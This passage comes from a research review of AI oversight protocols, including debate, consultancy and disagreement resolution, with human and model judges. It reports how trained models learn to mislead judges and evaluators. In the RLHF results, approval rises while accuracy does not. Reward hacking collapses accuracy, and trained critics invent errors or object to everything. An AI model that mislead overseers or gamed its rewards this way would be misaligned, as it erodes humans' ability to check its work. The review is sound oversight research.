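D was never above about 4% for either pair of models, so even a perfect judge of disagreements could add only a few points. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, and its accuracy implies that more than 200 of the answers it accepted were wrong. The protocol is close to OpenTrust, a deliberately useless protocol in which the judge always believes the model, except that here the judge believes two models when they agree.

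This may be why disagreement resolution helps weak judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the judge with the lowest unaided accuracy of the three tested, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for the two stronger judges.

### Cooperation with a model that wants to mislead

The researchers assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They think a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate and for disagreement resolution. This seems to understate the problem for disagreement resolution. In a debate, the honest side can't concede, so the judge at least hears the objection to a lie. In disagreement resolution, a lie succeeds as soon as the honest model gives in, because the judge then accepts the consensus.

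How easily the models gave in can be worked out from the reported frequencies of each kind of move:

| Model | Turns on which it abandoned a right answer | Turns on which it abandoned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched to its partner's answer almost every time, whether its own had been right or wrong, so a partner that refused to change its mind would usually have persuaded it. Kimi was much better at keeping right answers, which may help explain why its pair did best. Both models in these conversations were trying to be right, so the rates are only a rough guide to how often a deliberate liar could succeed.

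The researchers prompted a model to be more or less sycophantic, and accuracy on GPQA changed by less than one point. This test is inconclusive because sycophancy isn't deliberate deception. A better test would be to secretly instruct one of the two models to defend a wrong answer and count how often both models agreed on it. Debate would need the same test, since its judges did no better than chance even when both models were honest.

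### Why the results differ

The four projects changed several things at once:

| Project | What the judge decides | Who chooses the positions | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks, 2024 | Which of two answers is right | The experimenters, in the main test | Assigned consultancy | Better |
| | | | Direct answering, nothing hidden | Little or no gain |
| Programming and puzzles, February 2026 | Whether each solution is right | The models | Open consultancy | Usually worse |
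| Programming, puzzles and mathematics, May and June 2026 | Whether one solution is right | The proposer, with a critic free to agree | Open consultancy | Better in five of eight |
| | | | Solution only | Better in four of eight |
| Expert questions, disagreement resolution | Which answer is right | The models, which then had to defend them | Double consultancy | Worse |

Studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. Debate looks better when compared with assigned consultancy than with the judge's own answer or a solution shown without argument.

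The critic's freedom to agree is probably the largest difference between the 2024 study and the successful one in 2026. In an assigned debate, each answer always has a model defending it, so the judge learns nothing from which side a model takes and has to weigh the arguments. A critic that can choose its side gives the judge a second opinion, and a judge who can't follow the arguments can still gain by copying that opinion. None of these studies tested both a critic that was free to agree and a critic that had to object on the same problems, which would show how much of the gain comes from the arguments.

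How much debate helps also depends on the capability gap between the judge and the debaters. In the 2024 study, debate hurt both the weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters. In the May 2026 results, it didn't help the smallest judge, and it helped much less once Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a stronger one. Debate may therefore need a judge that is clearly weaker than the debaters but still able to use what they point out. The critic-advantage condition is a more precise version of this idea, although according to the paper that proposes it, the condition doesn't transfer neatly to debates with assigned sides.

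Why the results improved so much between February and May is less clear. Elasky and Nakasako's earlier judges had often faced two proposers who could both be wrong, the setup in which debate misled them most. But the models, the programming problems and the main measure also changed. The change in measure can't fully explain the improvement, because plain accuracy also rose in the later experiments.

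All the judges in these studies were language models. A person reading the 2024 logic debates might have understood the objection that Gemini Pro 1.5 failed to use.

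## Human judges, their prior beliefs and their AI stand-ins

Researchers often use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, analyses 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. But results from a model judge apply to people only if people respond to the arguments similarly. People have beliefs about the subject before the debate starts, as well as beliefs about how far to trust a machine.

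### Starting odds

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and to undervalue information that doesn't. The two can work together in oversight, since someone who expects the model to be right may notice mainly the evidence that supports its answer.

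Assigned consultancy is a poor test of this problem, because a judge who knows that the consultant is wrong half the time has no reason to trust it by default. Outside the laboratory, judges usually know that the model is right more often than not. Suppose a judge knows only that the model is right in a share a of cases. Before the judge has seen any evidence, the odds that the model's answer is right are

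a / (1 − a).

If a is 50%, the odds that the answer is right are even, and slight evidence against it should change the judge's mind. If a is 75%, the odds are 3 to 1, so evidence must be three times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right to bring the judge back to even odds. At 95%, it must be 19 times as likely. Some deference is therefore reasonable, and it becomes a bias only when the judge stops looking for errors or misreads the evidence.

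A judge can be in this position without having seen any answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is aligned. That person can guess what the model would say about itself, and already knows that the model is usually right about other things. They call this implicit consultancy, and suggest that researchers imitate it by showing judges the model's ordinary answer before the protocol begins.

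### Chatting with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with judges who saw the output of a mostly accurate model. The questions came from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Few participants could have done much better than chance on them without help.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a model-written argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. People who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

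The four-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, since each group gave only about 384 answers, so it doesn't show that the arguments helped. The experiment does show that people who talked to the model scored below the 75% they could have got by copying its answers. This agrees with a review of 106 earlier experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, in which people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better of the two, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

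### Sixteen hours of research

For the main experiment, the same researchers wanted more committed judges with better means of checking answers. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first gave probabilities for the possible answers. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After that they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Each person did about 16 hours of research in total.

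Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide them in checking its answer. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered three hypotheses. They expected this group to answer more questions correctly, to give higher final probabilities to the correct answers, and to raise those probabilities more between the start and the end. They measured probabilities as logits, log(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%.

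| Measure | With guidance | Without guidance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Final logit of the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Rise in that logit from start to finish | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

None of the hypotheses held, and all three differences were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The null result is fairly informative because the experiment was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions in 48, and the spread of the scores makes a gain of more than about one percentage point unlikely on these questions. Among the 67 people in the first of two waves, the guided group did significantly worse on every measure, but the second wave showed no such difference.

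GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than someone who copied them and skipped the research.

Poor guidance explains part of the failure. Domain experts judged that, on the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, an average of only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

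More worryingly, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Many reasoned that the answer must be right because they had found nothing against it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Although finding no objection after a good search is evidence for an answer, someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer by researching it, or at worst learn nothing. The rise in confidence therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to findings that fitted the answer, unless the sources on these 12 questions were unusually misleading. The research still had some value, because participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

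Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which is plausible, but the experiment can't separate that from the difficulty of the questions because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. A third group that researched the questions without seeing the answer would have shown how many people reach the same wrong conclusion by misunderstanding the law of evidence on their own.

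Both experiments used simple protocols, and the researchers say their results have little bearing on stronger ones, such as debate with several turns. But they also knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy.

### Judges chosen for their beliefs

Few people have strong views on Lojban, so the bias in those experiments came mainly from trust in the model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs about the subject itself. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

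The judges assessed 121 factual claims that scientific articles had confirmed or refuted, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. They first said whether they thought a claim was true, then took part in three rounds of debate or assigned consultancy with GPT-4o and answered again. They could ask questions but couldn't see the sources. The models could cite both reliable articles and misinformation, as they might on the open web. Each protocol produced 448 sessions.

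| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that this advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for sceptics, but debate improved both groups' accuracy by 7 points. The difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate. A direct test of whether the advantage depended on belief was not significant (p = 0.13).

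Judges' final verdicts were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right, but only 37% of the time when it was wrong. Mainstream judges resisted a wrong consultant in 29% of sessions, and sceptics did so in 47%. The paper suggests that disagreement often made judges resist, but judges who began by disagreeing with the consultant adopted its position about 60% of the time, so persuasion seems to have been a bigger problem than stubbornness.

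Debate's lead again depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be 70%, the same as with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, it would be 79%. In practice, judges would probably defer more often to a consultant they knew was usually right.

Confident judges usually kept their initial answer after a debate, whether it was right or wrong. Of those at least 70% confident in the right answer at the start, 13.1% switched to the wrong one after a debate and 26.7% after a consultancy. Of those equally confident in the wrong answer, 33.3% switched to the right one after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

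Debate also improved the Brier score of the judges' stated confidence, where lower is better, from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges scored only slightly better than that.

The comparison between protocols is flawed because the debate judges were more practised and more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 were barely more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. But people picked for thoughtful engagement might well get more out of any set of arguments.

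### Giving a model someone else's beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also tried to simulate their human judges. They had GPT-4o judge the same claims using personas, each made up of one participant's age, education, politics, religion and answers to the COVID-19 survey. With debate, judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%, and the human judges scored 70.1%.

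The paper takes the high scores as a sign that models with personas could supervise other models. They may make good judges, but a simulation that is 7 or 8 points more accurate than the person it simulates isn't a good substitute for that person in an experiment. It is also strange that a model becomes more accurate when given beliefs, half of them from sceptics. Differences in the instructions may be partly responsible. In the published consultancy prompts, at least, only the judge with a persona received rules about what counts as verified evidence.

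Agreement on individual claims is a better test of a stand-in than average accuracy. After debates, the model with a persona agreed with the human judge 66.1% of the time, and the model without one agreed 67.9% of the time. Rahman and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, but two accurate judges will often agree simply because both are right. If a person is right with probability h, a model with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

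h·m + (1 − h)(1 − m).

With the accuracies above, unrelated errors would produce agreement of about 61% for the model with a persona and 58% for the model without. The persona therefore brought the model no closer to the person, and the model with the persona agreed with the person only about 5 points more often than unrelated errors would predict. The persona was more useful in consultancies, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%.

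The researchers also used 184 claims about climate change to check whether their findings held on another subject, but only with AI judges, so human judges' beliefs about the climate remain untested in this work. Again, a consultant who was wrong misled the judges badly, and debate was more stable. About four in five of the claims were true, so a judge could have scored about 80% by calling every claim true.

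### One debate per person

People know a lot about COVID-19 and may have argued about it for years. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten less familiar topics, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, and roughly half chose correctly. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and gave up.

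Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both specific statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn, and participants then chose again. Each person saw only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. A separate group took part in assigned consultancies with the same model.

The main finding is that debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it, so their answers up to that point can be used to check this result. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper's appendix.

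| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 18 | 16 |
| Debate only | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 14 | 18 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 157 (48.5%) | 190 (58.6%) | 25 | 58 |

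In the debate-only group, 19 people corrected themselves and four were misled, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. This shows that people improved, but it isn't clear that they ended up better than guessing. Guessing would get 50% of these questions right, and with 92 people, a score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker still. The debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, mainly because its members with the wrong general belief got only 20% of the specific questions right at first, compared with 30–38% for such people in the other groups. When people are partly guessing, a group that starts unusually low will tend to rise when asked again, whatever its members read in between. After the sessions, the debate group was 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the uncertainty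 runs from about 6 points behind to 24 ahead.

Pooling the three debate groups removes most of the difference at the start and gives a more reliable estimate. Accuracy rose by 10 points instead of 16, and the final 58.6% is clearly above chance, so debate probably helped these people. Its 10-point lead over consultancy is still uncertain, with a range from about −2 to 22, because only 80 people took part in consultancies. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% but didn't improve their accuracy.

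Debate didn't overcome mistaken beliefs. Across the three groups, people who began with the wrong general belief improved from 28% to 44% accuracy on the specific questions, which is still below chance. Another group read a debate about one specific question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Its 89 members scored 58.4%, which isn't significantly above chance, though the researchers take it as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions.

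The answer key is another weak point, because the researchers wrote the statements and no domain experts checked them. One general statement marked as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but whether that is right depends on what counts as an organ.

### Votes and discussions

A panel might be more reliable than a single judge. Using answers they had already collected, the same researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer. The participants didn't know about the vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised the result to 65.3%.

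The researchers rank voting above discussion based on the size of the gains, but the voting groups gained more because they started lower. The final scores hardly differ, at 62.5% for voting and 62.2% for people who discussed the question with one to three others for a few minutes. Weighting by confidence added 2.8 points, which is two groups out of 72.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of what voting achieved. If three judges are each right with probability p and make unrelated errors, their majority is right with probability

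p²(3 − 2p).

By this formula, if three judges are each right 58.6% of the time, the overall accuracy of the people who read debates, their majority is right 62.8% of the time. A vote strengthens whatever most of the panel already tends to think, so when p is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. Three judges who are each right 44% of the time produce a majority that is right 41% of the time. The groups in which most members held the wrong general belief scored 41.7%.

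Discussion barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but it raised average confidence from 66% to 71%. In another group, each person discussed the question with two models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority only 5% of the time, so the discussion mainly produced conformity. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models. Those judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personas.

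### What models know and what people believe

The title of the paper contrasts people, who correct themselves, with weaker AI models, which do not. The models were weaker than the debaters, but most of them knew far more about the topics than the human judges did:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, three groups together | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
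| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are significant. The larger models had little left to learn, since the facts were probably in their training data. Qwen lost almost 10 points and still finished level with the human judges. The results show that debate can mislead a judge who would have been right without it. It remains unclear whether models are worse than people at using arguments about things they don't know, because the two kinds of judge started with such different knowledge.

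To give the models room to improve, the researchers told them what to believe, and half the time the instructions gave them the false general belief. This produced wrong answers before the debate, as intended, but the debate then affected the models differently from people with the wrong belief. Those people's accuracy had risen from 28% to 44%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

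Models instructed to hold a belief are poor stand-ins for people who actually hold it. Before the debate, people's specific answers matched their general belief 67% of the time, so for many people the two were only loosely connected. The models' answers matched 87% of the time. The models were also instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been unconvinced, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from the assigned point of view.

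The assigned beliefs also make the panel scores hard to interpret. Half the panels had a majority of judges with the false belief, and those panels voted correctly 12% of the time after the debate, compared with 95% for the other half. The overall accuracy of 54% is about the average of those two numbers.

People and Claude also differed in how their confidence related to accuracy. When people were at least 75% confident after a debate, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% across all their verdicts. Claude's confidence depended more on whether an answer fitted its assigned belief than on whether the answer was right. In the mixed discussions, models with the false belief reported average confidence above 84% but got fewer than a third of the questions right.

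The small models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. When its instructions gave it the true belief, Gemma was right 72% of the time if the correct side came first and 20% if it came second. Showing each debate in only one order could therefore have made debate look either very helpful or very harmful to Gemma's accuracy.

### When a model can replace a person

A model can serve as the judge in an experiment about model judges. For RLAIF, the researcher should test the model that will give the rewards, with the prompt it will have in training. Its errors are then part of what the experiment is meant to measure. The differences in results between GPT-5.2 and Gemma show that results from one model judge may not hold even for another.

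Models are also useful for choosing which protocols to test with people. They can judge every debate in both orders and under many variations, which would be too expensive with human judges. Some broad results hold across different judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy for all five kinds of judge that Rahman and colleagues compared, and for both people and GPT-4-Turbo in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. But the size of the advantage varied. It was 10 points for people and 22 for the model in Khan's experiments, and there was no advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in the 2026 experiments.

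Researchers can't yet use model judges to predict how much a protocol will help people, how often people will give up a mistaken belief, or how much they will trust a system that is usually right. These all depend on what the judge knew and believed beforehand, and neither personas nor assigned beliefs reproduced that prior knowledge and belief well. The people in these experiments were paid participants from online platforms, so they only roughly represent the trained staff a developer might employ.

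Researchers could check an AI stand-in fairly cheaply by giving people and the model the same few hundred transcripts, on questions that both are equally likely to get wrong without help. If the model changes its answers on the same questions as people do, and in the same direction, researchers could use it for the thousands of transcripts that would be too expensive to have people read.

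## Debate as a training method

In most experiments so far, judges read the output of models that were not being trained. Training a model on the judge's verdicts can make a good protocol fail, because it rewards mistakes that convince the judge, and these may be too rare to show up before training.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 39.9% are wrong in ordinary ways and 0.1% are wrong in a way this judge happens to find convincing. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of the convincing wrong ones. About 90% of its verdicts are correct, and a test on 200 answers would probably not include even one of the convincing wrong ones. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 100%:

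| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the judge approves | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 73% | 91% | 67% |
| 200 | 1% | 95% | 6% |

Real training is more complicated, but it also makes highly rewarded answers more common. Accuracy rises quickly at first because the judge is good at rejecting ordinary mistakes, then collapses as wrong answers that the judge approves, which were rare at first, become common. The approval rate rises with each row, so someone without an answer key would think the model was steadily improving.

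### People judging a model after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar effect with human evaluators. They trained two small open models, one to answer questions about QuALITY stories and justify its answers, and the other to write Python programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer against the story or ten minutes to check a program.

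The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Human errors before RLHF | Human errors after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
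|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | – | 18.3 points higher |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models' answers barely became more accurate. The story questions had only two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

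The reward for programs was a fairly good substitute for human judgment. When the researchers later compared it with their evaluators' verdicts, the correlation was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves. The trained model still produced work that misled people. The size of the effect may be different in current systems, since the models had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked under tight time limits with no critic to help them.

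### Training debaters to win

Debate might prevent some of this, because an opponent is rewarded for exposing whatever misleads the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provided the first evidence that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. The researchers used existing transcripts to teach Llama 3 8B to debate stories hidden from the judge, then trained it further by having it debate itself. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

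At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from both. A speech's reward r was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. It converted the two rewards into a target probability of preferring the first speech:

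1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂))).

The researchers set γ to 7 for debate. If the judge ends up 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the training target for preferring the first speech is about 0.80. The standard method would record only that the first speech was better, not by how much. The researchers trained the debaters without using the correct answers.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version before self-play. Similar training made consultants more persuasive, and the judge accepted their answer about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

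Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 68% with a single consultant, 75% with a consultant for each side and 77% with debate. Again, most of the gain over a single consultant came from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters answering each other. Accuracy was 72% when the judge read the two consultants separately and the researchers averaged its verdicts, so seeing the two sides together also helped.

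Training also affected the debaters and consultants differently. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant seems to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. GPT-4o, used as a new judge, ranked the debaters from different stages of training much as the original judge had, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned what persuaded one particular judge, whereas the debater had learned arguments that also persuaded other judges.

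The researchers assigned the debaters' sides, so the debaters never had to decide which answer was right. The study therefore shows that training can improve verdicts, but not that it makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### A proposer and a critic trained together

The August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues did measure the model's own answers. They trained the Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics in three ways, with the same frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

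- With one player, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers ask the judge eight times, and the reward r is the share of verdicts in the model's favour.
- With a critic, the model also plays a second role, in which it writes a critique of the solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is 1 − r, so if six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
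- With a rebuttal, the proposer can answer the critique before the judge decides.

A fourth run rewarded the model for matching the true answers. This gives an estimate of the accuracy the model could reach with a perfect judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The model started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% in the ceiling run. The critic therefore recovered

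(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the performance gap. This percentage is less certain than the gain itself, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its estimated range, the critic would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

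### Why stability matters more than the peak

The researchers found these peaks by checking the model's answers against the answer key. A developer without a key wouldn't know when to stop training. In the one-player runs, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so anyone who relied on the reward would have trained well past the peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much of the run, so training for too long did far less harm, which is a bigger practical advantage than the 2.1 points.

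The judge's verdicts explain at least part of the difference. Their Matthews correlation with the true answers stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one, so the reward kept favouring correct mathematics over persuasion. Without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A smaller experiment suggests why models tend to learn to persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. This gap was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a model may be able to exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, even a few problems on which the model can fool the judge could teach it a habit that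 it uses on all of them.

The critic may not be the only reason training stayed stable. In the debate runs, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and they used only about half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking. But when they matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, neither role seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run, and accuracy still didn't collapse. So slow learning probably isn't the whole explanation, though a one-player run with the same learning rate would have been a useful check.

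### What the reward did to the critic

In Elasky and colleagues' successful fixed-model experiments, the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Kenton's standard prompt also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. But agreeing with a solution made the judge more likely to approve it, which lowered the critic's reward. Late in training, the critic rarely agreed. A prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

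The trained critic often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. A critic that always objects no longer gives the judge a useful second opinion, so a result found with fixed models may not hold after training.

Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict would remove this incentive, but it requires an answer key. Kenton and colleagues tried it with a fixed proposer. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when they rewarded it for classifying the solutions correctly itself, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too reluctant to change its mind.

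The researchers also found that the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. A judge that rejects every solution also gives the proposer nothing to learn from, since right and wrong solutions earn the same reward. The final experiments used limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Accuracy and training behaviour were similar with all three limits, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words.

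The limits also prevent critics from explaining some errors clearly, because those explanations take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained with current models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. The positive result therefore applies to debate with carefully chosen constraints. Finding those constraints would be harder for a task without an answer key, since developers couldn't measure whether a given limit helped.

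### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a weaker judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems by itself. The one-player model then exploited the judge sooner. Adding a critic improved both the judge's verdicts and the accuracy of the solutions, and adding a rebuttal improved them further. With the weak judge and a rebuttal, the solutions were nearly as accurate as they had been with the standard judge and a critic.

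With the standard judge, the rebuttal had made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found much the same with fixed models, where judges almost always gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals. In training, though, an extra turn seems to become useful once a critic alone can no longer keep the judge reliable.

The debates with the weak judge were less reassuring, because the critic often invented errors and the proposer used its rebuttal partly to attack the critic in emphatic language. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read a rebuttal, perhaps because each side gave it a reason to doubt the other. The quality of the verdicts started lower with the rebuttal and the weak judge than with the critic and the standard judge, but it declined about as quickly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate of decline may matter more for the model's accuracy than how good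 the judge is at the start.

They also tested whether training could correct a model whose prompt told it to give wrong answers. This model started with much lower accuracy than the normally prompted one but reached a similar peak, with or without a critic, so the training rewards overrode the instruction. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model that had learned during training to mislead might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

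### Better answers from a worse judge

The 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics, but with a different result. Both debaters came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on true answers. But in the version with four turns, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly. Sometimes it approved a solution at first and then condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

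Accuracy could still rise because the proposer only needs a better chance of approval when it is right than when it is wrong. The chance itself can be small in both cases. Here are two imaginary judges, each reading answers of which 80% are right:

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts | Answers that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects almost everything | 20% | 5% | 35% | Right |
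| Approves almost everything | 90% | 92% | 74% | Wrong |

The first judge is usually mistaken, yet it rewards right answers four times as often as wrong ones. The second would look much better in a fixed-model test, but it slightly favours wrong answers. Developers who want only the proposer's first answer might therefore tolerate a poor judge, as long as it still rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. But the critic would still have learned to deceive, which matters if one model plays both roles, because the habits it learns as a critic could affect its other work.

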